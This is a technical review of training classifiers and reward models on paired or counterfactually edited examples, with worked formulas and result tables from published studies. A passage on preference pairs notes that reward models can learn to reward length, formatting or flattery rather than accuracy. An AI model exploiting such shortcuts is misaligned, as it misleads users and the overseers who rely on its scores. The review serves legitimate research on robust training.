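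The proof also assumes that words, edits and label changes are independent of one another. Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that human edits of real text can't satisfy this assumption, and that a badly chosen editing procedure could introduce bias into unbiased data. They offer the result only as a guideline for monitoring edits.

### Whether every correlation should go

Gardner and colleagues go further and argue that in language tasks every correlation between a single word and the label is spurious, even the one between "amazing" and positive reviews, because context can reverse any word's effect. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, disputes this using the example "the pizza was amazing". If reviewers like pizza, both "pizza" and "amazing" correlate with praise. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" usually leaves the sentiment unchanged, while replacing "amazing" with "greasy"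 reverses it. The correlation with "pizza" could easily disappear among other reviewers, but the one with "amazing" would disappear only if the word's meaning changed.

A balanced share doesn't prove that a word is irrelevant either. Suppose that "was" and "wasn't" are each as common in positive reviews as in negative ones. Then "delicious" also appears equally often in both, because "wasn't delicious" is as common as "was delicious". Neither word predicts the label alone, yet changing either one reverses it. Eisenstein concludes that a feature's correlation with the label is worth removing if the feature could change without changing the label, and that identifying such features requires knowledge of the task.

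Many of the features that trouble researchers fail that test. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) argues that in language tasks the label often depends on the correlated feature, so a classifier should use the feature but not rely on it alone.

In real traffic, the word "poison" could be weak but valid evidence of harmful intent, since people who want to poison a dog have good reason to use it. Training on complete pairs removes that evidence along with the exaggerated correlation. This doesn't matter when a prompt is clearly worded, but it might make a three-word prompt harder to classify. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (2022) describes the general dilemma that too little balancing leaves spurious correlations in the data, while too much discards meaningful signal. For a guard model, the right amount depends on whether over-refusals or missed attacks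 do the operator more harm.

### Why a classifier uses the confound at all

A clean confound can predict the label better than a noisy relevant feature, which may be why a classifier relies on "poison" when the same prompt also contains evidence of the user's intent. Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, make this idea precise using a linear model with one causal feature *x*₁, one non-causal feature *x*₂ and a hidden common cause *z*:

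*x*₁ = *bz* + *u*₁  *x*₂ = *cz* + *u*₂  *y* = *ax*₁ + *u*ᵧ

The *u* terms are independent random noise. Only *x*₁ affects *y*, but *x*₂ correlates with *y* because both depend on *z*. For film reviews, *x*₁ might be the words of praise or blame and *x*₂ the genre.

If *x*₁ is measured perfectly, least-squares regression, which fits a weighted sum of the two features to *y*, gives *x*₁ the weight *a* and the confound *x*₂ the weight zero, even though *x*₂ correlates with the label. If *a*, *b*, *c* and all the other variances equal 1, adding measurement noise with a variance of 1 to *x*₁ moves the weights from 1 and 0 to 0.6 and 0.2. With a noise variance of 3, both weights are 0.33. As the noise grows without limit, the weight on *x*₁ approaches zero and the weight on *x*₂ approaches 0.5. The regression uses *x*₂ because *x*₂ contains information about *z*, and therefore about the part of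 *x*₁ that the noise hides.

Text has no measurement noise in the ordinary sense, but Kaushik and colleagues argue that a similar effect arises when a network learns to represent a feature imperfectly from limited data. On this account, a guard model relies on the word "poison" because it represents that word precisely and the user's intent only roughly.

Pairing breaks the link between *x*₁ and *z*. For each text, the editor supplies one value of *x*₁ that fits the label and one that fits the opposite label, while *x*₂ stays the same. The two features no longer vary together, so *x*₂ gets a weight of zero however noisy the measurement of *x*₁ is. This argument also requires texts in both classes to have partners, as they did in the rewritten film reviews.

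Causation could also run the other way. An annotator derives the label from the prompt, but the user's intent came first and produced the prompt. In this second model, *x*₂ gets some weight even without measurement noise, because the words are an imperfect sign of the intent. The editor must then write the prompt that the same user would have written with a different intent. If the editor succeeds, *x*₂ again does not help prediction.

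Kaushik and colleagues derived a prediction from the model and tested it on real text. If the passages that people edit correspond to *x*₁, replacing them with random words during training should make a classifier depend more on confounds and perform especially badly on new sources. Replacing the remaining text should harm performance on new sources less, and might even improve it. They trained a linear support vector machine and BERT, a pretrained neural network, on 1,700 film reviews and tested both on other film reviews and on Yelp reviews of businesses.

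| Classifier | Text replaced in training | Change on film reviews, in points | Change on Yelp, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Edited passages | about −11 | −28.7 |
| Linear | Everything else | about −10 | +1.5 |
| BERT | Edited passages | −18.4 | −31.4 |
| BERT | Everything else | −16.1 | −13.6 |

The two replacements reduced performance by about the same amount on film reviews and by very different amounts on Yelp, as the model predicts. But removing the rest of the text also reduced BERT's performance considerably on Yelp, so that text must have contained something useful besides confounds. The pattern did not appear when an automatic method chose the passages by measuring which words most influenced a classifier, which supports using human judgement to identify what decides the label. Kaushik and colleagues call the analysis speculative, since real text does not divide neatly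 into *x*₁ and *x*₂.

### Changing the confound instead of the label

An editor can also keep the label and change the confound. *Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization* (Feder, Wald and colleagues, 2023) analyses these label-preserving pairs using hospital notes. Patients with certain conditions tend to see certain caregivers, so a classifier can predict the condition from a caregiver's writing style and then fail at another hospital.

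Feder and colleagues use a causal model with a label *Y* (the condition), an attribute *C* (the caregiver) and a text *X*. Part of the text, *X*\*, is unaffected by *C* and contains all the text's information about *Y*. The relationship between *C* and *Y* may change arbitrarily from one hospital to the next, while everything else stays fixed. They prove that the best classifier for data in which *C* and *Y* are independent uses only *X*\*. This classifier has the same error rate at every hospital the model allows, and no classifier has a lower worst-case error. To approximate data with this independence, they generate a version of each note in every caregiver's style, give all versions the original label, and train on the whole set. If the versions are exact, the expected loss equals the loss on data in which *C* and *Y* are independent.

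To make label-preserving pairs in the worked example, the team rewrites each of the 2,000 prompts to add or remove "poison" without changing what the user wants. The resulting dataset has 1,000 unsafe and 1,000 safe prompts with the word and 1,000 of each without it, the same counts as with label-changing partners for both classes. However, the rewrites leave other differences between the classes largely intact. If unsafe prompts are also shorter on average, length remains nearly as predictive as before, whereas label-changing partners of equal length would have balanced it. The team therefore has to identify the confound to write label-preserving pairs, while writing label-changing pairs requires identifying what decides the label.

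A team that can name the confound can reweight its existing examples, which takes less work than rewriting them. Each example gets the weight P(*y*)P(*c*)/P(*y*, *c*). In the worked example, the 1,800 prompts that follow the correlation get a weight of 0.56 each and the 200 exceptions get a weight of 5, so all four groups count equally. With unlimited data, reweighting leads to the same classifier as exact rewriting. With limited data it is inefficient, because 200 prompts carry half the total weight. By the usual formula for effective sample size, the 2,000 weighted prompts are equivalent to about 720 equally weighted ones.

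Feder and colleagues compare the methods through upper bounds on the error rate in data where *C* and *Y* are independent. With *N* original examples, each bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

reweighting: weighted training error + √(2*d*₂ log(1/δ)/*N*) + *d*∞ log(1/δ)/*N*

rewriting: training error on all versions + √(log(1/δ)/*N*) + *D* + λ

*d*₂ and *d*∞ grow as the confound and the label become more strongly dependent. *D* is the average distance between the distributions of the generated texts and the texts the caregivers would have written, and λ is a further penalty for inexact versions. Reweighting therefore needs more data when the correlation is strong. Rewriting avoids this need but adds an error that more data will not reduce. Upper bounds can't establish which method is better in a particular case, but reweighting can't fill an empty group, such as the benign prompts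 missing from the password game.

The experiments mostly favour rewriting. In one, Feder and colleagues sampled 1,000 restaurant reviews so that mentioning the food correlated with the rating, then tested on reviews where that correlation had changed. Accuracy was 64% with ordinary training, 68% with reweighting, and 75% when GPT-4 rewrote reviews to add or remove mentions of food. Extra reviews that GPT-4 wrote without regard to the causal model reduced accuracy to 62%, so the gain didn't come simply from having more text.

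The gain over reweighting was smaller in one task on hospital notes, where the method estimated a rewritten note's vector representation instead of its wording. The task was to find leftover demographic details in notes from other hospitals, and the F1 score was 66.9 with ordinary training, 70.0 with reweighting and 71.9 with the estimated representations. In synthetic data with a strong correlation, rewriting kept its advantage even when the team moved the confound only about a fifth of the way to its new value. However, the confound there was a separate set of numbers, and an editor can rarely change the style of real text without changing something else.

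### Sensitivity and indifference

A classifier learns from a label-changing pair to respond to whatever the edit changed. If the edit changed several things, the pair does not show which of them matters. The pair also does not include the same request with and without "poison", so it gives no direct evidence that adding the word should not change the label.

A label-preserving pair shows the classifier that the confounding word doesn't change the label. The classifier learns to ignore the word because it must give the same answer with or without it. But a classifier could also ignore the word by calling every prompt safe, so it has to learn what makes a prompt unsafe from the original labels or from label-changing pairs. In their 2021 survey, Feder and colleagues describe adding a penalty to the loss when a classifier's predictions for the two texts in a label-preserving pair disagree. Ordinary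 training on both texts uses only their labels, not the fact that they are paired.

### What the argument assumes

For label-changing pairs, the conclusion that shared confounds stop predicting the label depends on four assumptions, in addition to partners for both classes:

1. The labels are correct. If an edit fails to make a dangerous prompt safe, the "safe" partner trains the classifier to allow a dangerous request.
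2. The edits cover the features that decide the label. The arithmetic makes every shared feature uninformative, whether it is a confound or not. If harm depends on both the intended act and its target, and editors only ever change the act, the target will also seem irrelevant.
3. The confounds stay unchanged. An editor who removes "poison" whenever a prompt becomes safe preserves the correlation that the pair was meant to break.
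4. No edit trace belongs to one class. Otherwise the trace can replace the old confound, as it does when only unsafe prompts have partners.

The third assumption can be hard even to define. Feder and colleagues give the example of converting a text from American to British English. "Colors" must become "colours", but it is unclear whether "congress" should become "parliament", because that depends on whether the text's topic counts as part of the dialect. Someone who converts a harmful request into a harmless one has to make similar decisions about its tone, detail and topic.

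In the film-review work, the quality of the edits affected accuracy. Kaushik and colleagues compared human rewrites with those of four programs that reverse a text's sentiment. Linear classifiers trained on originals and human rewrites scored 85.6% on Yelp, while those trained on the same number of original reviews without partners scored 81.9%. When a program wrote the partners, accuracy ranged from 67.8% to 81.3%, so all four programs did worse than no pairing. The comparison does not show which assumption the programs violated.

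## Training objectives that use the link between partners

The simplest way to train on paired examples is to add both members of each pair to the training set and discard the record of which examples belong together. Other methods keep that record and add a loss term that compares the two members directly.

### Ordinary cross-entropy on both members

Cross-entropy treats the two members as unrelated examples, but their effects on training partly cancel. Suppose a linear classifier gives the unsafe member of a label-changing pair a probability *p*₁ of being unsafe and gives the safe member a probability *p*₀. For a feature that has the same value *v* in both members, the pair's gradient on that feature's weight is

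*v* · (*p*₁ + *p*₀ − 1)

If the classifier relies on the word "poison" and gives both prompts a probability of 0.9, the bracket equals 0.8 and training lowers the word's weight. If the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, the bracket is zero and the pair no longer changes that weight. A more flexible network could reach 0.9 and 0.1 by memorizing the two prompts or recognizing the editor's style, and still rely on "poison" in other prompts. Its cross-entropy on the pair would be the same as that of a network that had learned to use the intent.

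Researchers still train on both partners without a loss term that compares them. In *Did Models Learn Sufficiently?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) look for the regions of an image whose removal would push a classifier towards a wrong class. They fill in those regions and train on the altered copy with the original label. Their loss is the usual loss on the original plus a constant times the usual loss on the copy. With CLIP, they report gains of 5.70% on ImageNet, a standard photo collection, and 18.04% on ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, sculptures and other renditions of the same kinds of object.

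### Logit pairing

For label-preserving pairs, a natural extra term penalizes the classifier for scoring the two members differently. Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, did this for comments that differ only in an identity word. Their method, counterfactual logit pairing, works on the logit, which is the classifier's score before conversion to a probability. If *g*(*x*) is the logit of a comment *x*, *f*(*x*) is the resulting probability and *x*′ is the comment with another identity word, the total loss is

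Σ *J*(*f*(*x*), *y*) + λ Σ |*g*(*x*) − *g*(*x*′)|

Here *J* is cross-entropy and λ weights the penalty. Suppose the classifier gives "Some people are gay" a logit of 2.1 and "Some people are straight" a logit of −0.3, or toxicity probabilities of 89% and 43%. The logits differ by 2.4, so the penalty is 0.12 with λ = 0.05 and 2.4 with λ = 1.

The penalty does not use the label, so raising the lower score reduces the penalty as much as lowering the higher one. Training with λ = 5 lowered the predicted toxicity of "Some people are gay" from 0.98 to 0.14 and raised that of "Some people are straight" from 0.02 to 0.14.

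Logit pairing fails when the identity word does affect the label. "That's so gay" is an insult, but "That's so straight" is not. The model with λ = 5 misclassified 83 toxic comments that the ordinary model had classified correctly, while only 20 changed in the other direction. One of the researchers judged that 27 of the 83 had a partner that deserved a different label. Garg and colleagues also tried applying the penalty only to non-toxic comments, where they expected fewer such cases. The average gap on toxic comments still fell from 0.241 to 0.029, because the network had learned similar vectors for all the identity words and so treated them alike in all comments.

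The benefit was also mostly limited to the 35 words used in training. On held-out words, the average gap in predicted toxicity was 0.091 for the ordinary model and 0.076 with λ = 5. A team that uses logit pairing therefore needs a nearly complete list of the confounding words.

One response is to change the target. Kumar, Deshpande and Sharma (2023), in *Causal Effect Regularization*, first estimate how much an attribute affects the label, then train the classifier to respond by that amount. For an estimated effect *T*, the penalty is

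[ (*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′)) − *T* ]²

If *T* is zero, this again pushes the two outputs together. If *T* is 0.2, the outputs should differ by 0.2. For a simplified linear classifier, Kumar and colleagues prove that training selects the right classifier as long as the estimates rank the attributes correctly. But *T* is an average over many texts, so it can't require a large gap for "That's so gay" and no gap for "Some people are gay".

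### Variance within a group

Label-preserving examples don't have to come from an editor. Several photographs of the same person wearing glasses share a label and differ in lighting, posture and background. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen (2017), in *Conditional Variance Penalties and Domain Shift Robustness*, put such photographs into groups and penalized differences in the predictions within each group. Their penalty is

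λ · (1/*m*) Σ*ⱼ* (1/|*Sⱼ*|) Σ*ᵢ* (*g*(*xᵢ*) − μ*ⱼ*)²

*Sⱼ* is a group of examples with the same label and the same underlying object, and the inner sum runs over its members. μ*ⱼ* is the group's average logit, and *m* is the number of groups. An example without partners forms a group of one and adds nothing. For the logits 2.1 and −0.3, the average is 0.9 and the variance is 1.44. The variance of a pair is a quarter of the squared gap, so its gradient with respect to the logits grows with the gap, while the gradient of logit pairing stays the same size.

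The penalty covers whatever varies within a group, so nobody has to name the confounds. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen prove a guarantee for a logistic classifier when the confounds act linearly on the image. With unlimited data and an unlimited penalty weight, the classifier reaches the lowest possible worst-case loss under arbitrarily large changes in the confounds, while one trained without the penalty has infinite worst-case loss. The proof requires at least as many linked examples as the confounds have dimensions.

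In one experiment, models had to tell stick-figure drawings of children from those of adults. The children moved more than the adults in the 20,000 training images, but the researchers reversed this pattern in the test images. Ordinary training had a test error rate of 41%. Adding the penalty on only 50 linked pairs reduced it to 9%.

The penalty can increase error if the confound still predicts the label after deployment. In a test with photographs of horses and elephants, the researchers linked 250 elephant photographs to greyscale copies, which discouraged the classifier from using colour. Error on ordinary photographs rose from 24% to 30%, since grey is good evidence for an elephant. When the researchers made the horses grey and the elephants reddish-brown, the error stayed at 30% with the penalty but exceeded 50% without it. The classifier can also still use a confound that never varies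 within a group, such as a photographer's style when one photographer took all of a person's pictures.

### Gradient supervision

Label-changing pairs need a different term, because their scores should differ. In *Learning What Makes a Difference from Counterfactual Examples and Gradient Supervision*, Teney, Abbasnedjad and van den Hengel (2020) used the direction of the edit. For a safe example **x***ᵢ* and its unsafe partner **x***ⱼ*, both represented as vectors, the edit is **d** = **x***ⱼ* − **x***ᵢ*. The gradient **g** of the classifier's score at **x***ᵢ* gives the direction in which the score rises fastest. The added loss is one minus the cosine of the angle between them:

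L = 1 − (**g** · **d**) / (‖**g**‖ ‖**d**‖)

Suppose each prompt has two features, harmful intent and the word "poison", each equal to 1 if present and 0 if absent. A classifier adds them and labels the prompt unsafe if the total is above 1.5. If both prompts in a pair contain the word but only one is harmful, the totals are 2 and 1, and the classifier labels both correctly. But it would miss a harmful request without the word, because the total would be 1. The gradient of the total is (1, 1) and the edit between the paired prompts is (1, 0), so gradient supervision adds a loss of 0.29. That loss falls to zero only when the word has no weight. Gradient supervision can therefore detect reliance on a feature that both prompts share, even when the classifier labels both correctly.

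The weakness of gradient supervision is that **d** contains everything the edit changed. If the editor's safe versions are also more formal, formality becomes part of the direction the classifier has to follow, and a classifier that correctly ignores formality is then penalized. Gradient supervision therefore rewards the use of an edit trace, which cross-entropy only permits. Pairing both classes reduces this problem, as it does in ordinary training.

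The method also assumes that partners lie close together in the vector space, because a gradient describes the score only near one point. It adds two passes of backpropagation (the procedure that computes gradients) per batch. Teney and colleagues tested it on small networks and left large language models to future work.

### The partner as a hard negative

A hard negative is an example from the other class that the network represents as very similar. The supervised contrastive loss that Khosla and colleagues defined compares an example with its partner only by chance, but a researcher can place the partner in every batch. With **z***ₚ* for another example of the same class, **z***_q* for the partner and **z***ₙ* for the other negatives, the loss for example *i* becomes

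L*ᵢ* = −log [ exp(**z***ᵢ*·**z***ₚ*/τ) / ( exp(**z***ᵢ*·**z***ₚ*/τ) + exp(**z***ᵢ*·**z***_q*/τ) + Σ*ₙ* exp(**z***ᵢ*·**z***ₙ*/τ) ) ]

The pressure on each negative is proportional to its exponential term. If the partner's similarity to example *i* is 0.9, an ordinary negative's is 0.3, and τ is 0.1, the partner receives about 400 times as much pressure as the ordinary negative. Suppose examples *i*, *p* and *q* are all photographs. Representing photographic style raises the similarity of *i* to *p* and to *q* equally, so the network has to represent the knife or the spoon to separate *p* from *q*.

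That concentration also magnifies mistakes, because an edit that fails to change the label produces a false negative with 400 times the influence of an ordinary one. The loss also requires partners to be far apart without specifying in what respect, so a difference in image sharpness left by the editing model would satisfy it.

Fan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Unlock the Potential of Counterfactually-Augmented Data in Out-Of-Distribution Generalization*, split each text's representation into a component along the classifier's decision direction and a remainder **h**⊥, which does not affect the prediction. They add the penalty ‖**h**⊥ − **h**′⊥‖² for partners with remainders **h**⊥ and **h**′⊥, so partners can differ without penalty only in the component that decides the label.

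Another penalty treats the original and edited texts as two environments and favours features that predict the label in the same way in both. Fan and colleagues added it because an edit usually changes only some of the relevant features. For instance, editors of film reviews mostly replaced words, and a model trained on their pairs made mistakes on sentences whose structure determined the meaning.

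### How much the loss adds to the data

Several of these groups trained models without partner examples, with partners and an ordinary loss, and with partners and a loss that links them. Comparing the three separates the effect of the data from that of the objective.

| Experiment | Measure | No partners | Partners, ordinary loss | Partners, linked loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues, identity words | Gap in predicted toxicity (lower is better) | 0.140 | 0.127 | 0.007 |
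| Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen, image quality | Error with the confound reversed | 65% | about 65% | 13% |
| Teney and colleagues, film reviews | Accuracy on Yelp | 82.8% | 87.4% | 88.8% |
| Teney and colleagues, sentence inference | Accuracy on MultiNLI, another inference dataset | 46.0% | 42.4% | 46.8% |
| Fan and colleagues, human edits of reviews | Average accuracy on three other datasets | 90.3% | 91.6% | 93.0% |
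| Fan and colleagues, one program's edits of reviews | Average accuracy on three other datasets | 90.3% | 81.6% | 87.5% |

The top two rows use label-preserving pairs, and nearly all of the improvement came from the loss. The image-quality experiment, in which a classifier had to detect glasses, shows why. The researchers had compressed every training photograph that showed glasses, so low quality predicted glasses. They then paired 5,000 of those photographs with copies compressed to a slightly different degree. The copies were also low-quality pictures of people with glasses, so they left the correlation intact and did not improve the results of ordinary training. The variance penalty could use the small difference within each pair. Full-quality copies would have weakened the correlation and would probably have helped ordinary training too.

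The comparison in the top row favours logit pairing, because the penalty directly reduces almost the same gap the researchers measured. Every method performed nearly the same on ordinary comments, with an AUC between 0.962 and 0.964.

With label-changing pairs, the added data can account for much more of the gain than the training objective. On edited film reviews, Teney and colleagues raised accuracy from 55.3% to 88.7% by adding the partners, then to 91.2% by also adding gradient supervision. This is consistent with the fact that, when every pair is complete, features left unchanged by the edit appear equally often with each label.

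In sentence inference, by contrast, the added data reduced accuracy on the other dataset, and gradient supervision restored it. But when the researchers linked examples at random as a control, accuracy was 45.7%, so most of the recovery did not depend on having the right partners. The same control supports the method elsewhere. Random links reduced accuracy on Yelp to 57.4%. When a classifier had to list the objects in unfamiliar combinations, random links scored 56.1, compared with 57.7 for true partners and 56.0 for the ordinary loss.

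Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen ran a similar check on a classifier that distinguishes men from women in photographs. They penalized variance across each whole class instead of across pictures of the same person, and found no improvement when they reversed the confound.

The bottom row of the table shows the limits of a better objective. Training on one program's edits lowered the accuracy of RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, by 8.7 points. The additional penalties recovered 5.9 of those points, leaving the model 2.8 points less accurate than when it was trained without partners.

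### Preference pairs

The largest use of pairs in language-model training looks different, because the two members are answers to the same question. A reward model is a network that gives an answer *A* to a question *Q* a score *s*(*Q*, *A*), and developers use it to train a language model towards higher-scoring answers. Its training data are pairs in which a person or another model preferred one answer. The usual formula, named after Bradley and Terry, gives the probability that *A*₁ is the preferred answer as

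P(*A*₁ preferred) = σ( *s*(*Q*, *A*₁) − *s*(*Q*, *A*₂) )

where σ converts any number to a probability. Scores of 1.2 and 0.4 give a probability of 69%. Training makes the observed preferences as probable as possible.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without a separate reward model and trains the language model on the same pairs. In place of *s* it uses

β · log [ π(*A* | *Q*) / π₀(*A* | *Q*) ]

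where π is the probability that the current model gives the answer, π₀ is the probability under the model before this training, and β is a constant.

Both objectives use the link between partners because they depend only on the difference between the two scores. Any part of the score that depends on the question alone cancels, so reacting to an alarming word in the question cannot by itself lower the loss. Differences between the answers don't cancel, and a preferred answer may be more accurate than the other answer but also longer, better formatted and more flattering. The label doesn't show which of these differences led annotators to prefer it. If annotators usually prefer the longer answer because longer answers tend to contain more correct information, a reward model can learn to reward length.

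Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) built more controlled pairs in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*. In their method, Crome, a language model lists the attributes that should determine an answer's quality, such as factual accuracy and relevance. It then rewrites an existing answer to make one of those attributes better or worse while changing little else, and the better version is labeled as preferred.

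Even a controlled rewrite can alter other features, because a clearer answer may also be longer. Crome therefore pairs the same two answers with an unrelated question and labels them a tie. Neither answer is relevant any more, so the difference in length should not affect the score. The target preference probability for a tie is 0.5, which the reward model reaches by giving both answers the same score. Ties thus serve the same purpose for a reward model as logit pairing does for a classifier. Before training, the researchers keep only the new pairs on which an ordinary reward model is wrong or unsure.

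On RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model prefers the better of two answers, Srivastava and colleagues report that Crome improved average accuracy by up to 5.4 points, with gains of up to 13.2 points in the safety category and 7.2 in reasoning. These figures measure the whole method, including the rewrites, the ties and the filtering, so they don't show how much the controlled pairs contributed on their own.

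Even with tie labels, a reward model might learn to score irrelevant answers equally yet still reward length in relevant ones. Tie labels can also be wrong, because two irrelevant answers are not always equally good. If one contains instructions for making a weapon, it is worse than a harmless answer whatever the question, and a tie label would train the reward model to ignore the difference.

Preference data do not reliably protect a model from shortcuts. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) compares three ways of training a language model. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains it to imitate good answers, DPO uses preference pairs, and Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) uses single answers marked as good or bad. The comparison used synthetic tasks in mathematics, instruction-following and answering questions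 about documents, with the degree of spurious correlation set at 10% or 90%.

The higher level often made the models worse. DPO and KTO were relatively robust in mathematics, while SFT did better on complex tasks that depended on a long context. Shuieh and colleagues conclude that no method is best on every task. KTO does not require paired answers, so pairing alone can't explain the robustness it shared with DPO in mathematics. Both methods also learn from bad answers, which SFT does not use, and that may matter more than whether each bad answer is paired with a good one.

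## Evidence from edited text in sentiment, inference and hate speech

Researchers have tested paired data in text classification for longer than in any other area. Most of the experiments date from 2019 to 2023 and use models such as BERT and RoBERTa. These are far smaller than current language models, which may gain more or less from paired data.

### Edited film reviews

Kaushik and colleagues took 2,500 film reviews from IMDb, half positive and half negative, and gave each one to two crowd workers. The workers reversed the sentiment by swapping adjectives, adding sarcastic quotation marks, and changing star ratings mentioned in the text. Each edit took about five minutes and paid $0.65. The researchers inspected every edited review, rejected about 2%, and kept one edit per original. They used 1,707 pairs for training, 488 for testing, and the rest for validation.

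They then trained classifiers on the originals, the edits or both, and measured accuracy on original and edited reviews separately. The linear classifier was a support vector machine.

| Training reviews | Linear, tested on originals | Linear, tested on edits | BERT, tested on originals | BERT, tested on edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 originals | 80.0% | 51.0% | 87.4% | 82.2% |
| 1,700 edits | 58.3% | 91.2% | 80.4% | 90.8% |
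| Both (3,400) | 83.7% | 87.3% | 88.5% | 95.1% |
| 3,400 originals | 85.1% | 54.3% | 90.2% | 86.1% |
| 19,000 originals | 87.8% | 60.9% | 93.2% | 88.3% |

The linear classifier fails in both directions because editing reverses the correlations, as it did for "poison". In the original reviews, "horror" goes with negative opinions and "romantic" with positive ones, and in the edited reviews the opposite holds. After training on both halves, these words were no longer among the linear classifier's strongest features. Adding more original reviews helped much less, and even 19,000 extra ones left the linear classifier at 60.9% on edited reviews.

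After training on 1,700 original reviews, BERT was only about five percentage points less accurate on edited reviews than on original ones. Kaushik and colleagues suggest that pretraining had exposed it to text in which the spurious patterns did not hold.

The edited test reviews favour classifiers trained on edits, since the same pool of workers wrote the training and test edits. They also seem easy to classify. The linear classifier scored 91.2% when trained and tested on edits, but 80.0% when trained and tested on originals, perhaps because editors tended to insert plain words such as "great" and "bad".

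BERT could also tell original reviews from edited ones with 77.3% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. A classifier trained on both might therefore learn a separate rule for each. Such a classifier would apply its rule for unedited text to ordinary reviews from another website and gain nothing from the edits, so tests on other sources help check for this problem. Kaushik and colleagues tested five types of classifier on Amazon reviews, Twitter posts and Yelp reviews, comparing training on 3,400 originals with training on a mix of originals and edits of the same total size. Classifiers trained on the mix did better in 14 of the 15 comparisons. For BERT, the gains were 5.1 points on Amazon, 3.6 on Twitter and 4.1 on Yelp.

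Those comparisons match the amount of data but not the effort needed to collect it. Film reviews with star ratings are plentiful online, so adding another original takes almost no work, while an edit takes someone five minutes. It would be fairer to compare the 1,700 edits with the 19,000 originals, but Kaushik and colleagues did not report how a classifier trained on those originals performed on the three other sources.

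### Edited inference items

The same project edited SNLI, which uses three labels to describe how a hypothesis sentence relates to a premise sentence. For each item, one group of workers rewrote the hypothesis to fit each of the other two labels, and another group did the same with the premise. If the premise is "Students are inside of a lecture hall", the hypothesis "Students are indoors" follows from it, and an editor can create a contradiction by moving the students to a soccer field. Other workers checked the labels, and the researchers discarded about 9% of the data. The training set had about 1,700 originals and 6,600 edits.

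SNLI has a known confound: the people who wrote its hypotheses had habits that reveal the label. The task requires the premise, yet a network trained on the full dataset with only the hypotheses is right 69% of the time, compared with 34.7% for always choosing the most common label. Editing the premise targets this confound because the same hypothesis then appears with different labels. After training on the edits alone, the hypothesis-only network scored 32.4% on the original test items, so it was no longer learning to predict the label from the writers' habits.

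The effect on a classifier that sees both sentences was less clear. BERT trained on the combined 8,300 originals and edits scored 64.6% on items with edited premises, compared with 44.6% after training on 8,300 originals and 54.3% after training on all 500,000. On the original test items it scored 73.5%, 4.3 points lower than after training on 8,300 originals. Kaushik and colleagues did not test these models on inference data from another source.

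### Testing on pairs

Edited items are easier to justify as test data than as training data. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* describes contrast sets for ten datasets, with tasks ranging from classifying film reviews to grammatical parsing. Specialists, usually the people who had built the dataset, wrote the edits without looking at any model's answers. Most edits took one to three minutes, so a set of 1,000 took one person roughly a week.

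Models close to the best available in 2020 did worse on every edited set than on the original examples. BERT's accuracy on film reviews fell from 93.8% to 84.2%, and RoBERTa's on BoolQ's yes-or-no questions fell from 86.1% to 71.1%. The models got an original and all its edits right even less often, in 77.8% of groups for the reviews and 59.0% for BoolQ. These two shares are not comparable because a review has one edit, while a BoolQ question has nearly five on average.

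To test whether the edits were harder to answer than the originals, researchers who had not written the edits answered at least 100 of each from four datasets. On film reviews, their accuracy was 94.3% on originals and 93.9% on edits. Their largest drop was 6.8 points, on a reading-comprehension dataset where the model's accuracy dropped 15.1 points.

A contrast set can reveal a model's errors near a particular example but can't rule them out, because nobody can write every possible edit. Missing edits only leave some errors undetected in a test, but they do more harm in training, because the classifier learns from the edits that exist, including any habits their writers shared. The contrast-set researchers deliberately supplied no training edits made in the same way as the test edits, because a model trained on them might find a new simple rule that fits them. The 20-point gain on edited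 premises in Kaushik's experiment is open to this objection, since the training and test edits came from the same process.

### Do the gains transfer?

Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, tested whether training on the inference edits helps on MNLI, an inference dataset whose premises come from ten kinds of text, while SNLI's all describe scenes. They trained RoBERTa on three sets: the 8,300 originals and edits, 8,300 unedited SNLI items, and the 1,700 originals alone. They made 20 runs with varying settings for each kind of training data, and repeated the sampling of unedited items five times.

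The edits improved on the 1,700 originals, but median accuracy was no better than with 8,300 unedited items. This is consistent with Teney and colleagues' finding that adding partners with an ordinary loss lowered accuracy on the same kind of transfer.

Huang and colleagues suggest that the benefit over the small set came from variety of wording. The 1,700 originals contain 21,500 different four-word sequences, the edited set contains 42,500, and the unedited set of equal size contains 60,200. Because an edit repeats most of its original, it adds less new language than a new item does. On this account, pairing has a drawback that balanced counts don't capture, because each additional example removes a correlation but teaches the classifier relatively little about the rest of the language.

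In SNLI, negation words such as "no" are associated with contradiction. One diagnostic set tests whether models rely on this association by adding "and false is not true" to every hypothesis, which leaves the correct label unchanged. RoBERTa did worse on this set after training on the edited examples than after training on either unedited set. Huang and colleagues speculate that the editors strengthened the association, and adding "not" is an easy way to turn a true statement into a contradiction.

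Cost is the other half of the dispute. Khashabi, Khot and Sabharwal (2020), in *More Bang for Your Buck*, asked how cheap an edit has to be before it is a better purchase than a new example. Crowd workers edited 4,000 BoolQ questions, changing at most four terms and trying to reverse the answer, until the researchers had 17,000 questions in groups. If a new question costs 1, an edit costs *r*, and each group has *c* questions including the original, then a budget *b* buys *C* groups:

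*b* = (1 + (*c* − 1)*r*) · *C*

If each original question costs 1, a team with a budget of 1,500 gets 1,500 questions without editing. If the team instead builds groups of one original and three edits, and each edit costs a third as much as an original, a group costs 2 and the team gets 750 groups, or 3,000 questions. If an edit costs 0.6 times as much as an original (*r* = 0.6), the team gets about 2,140 questions. At *r* = 1 it gets 1,500, the same number as without editing, but from only 375 originals.

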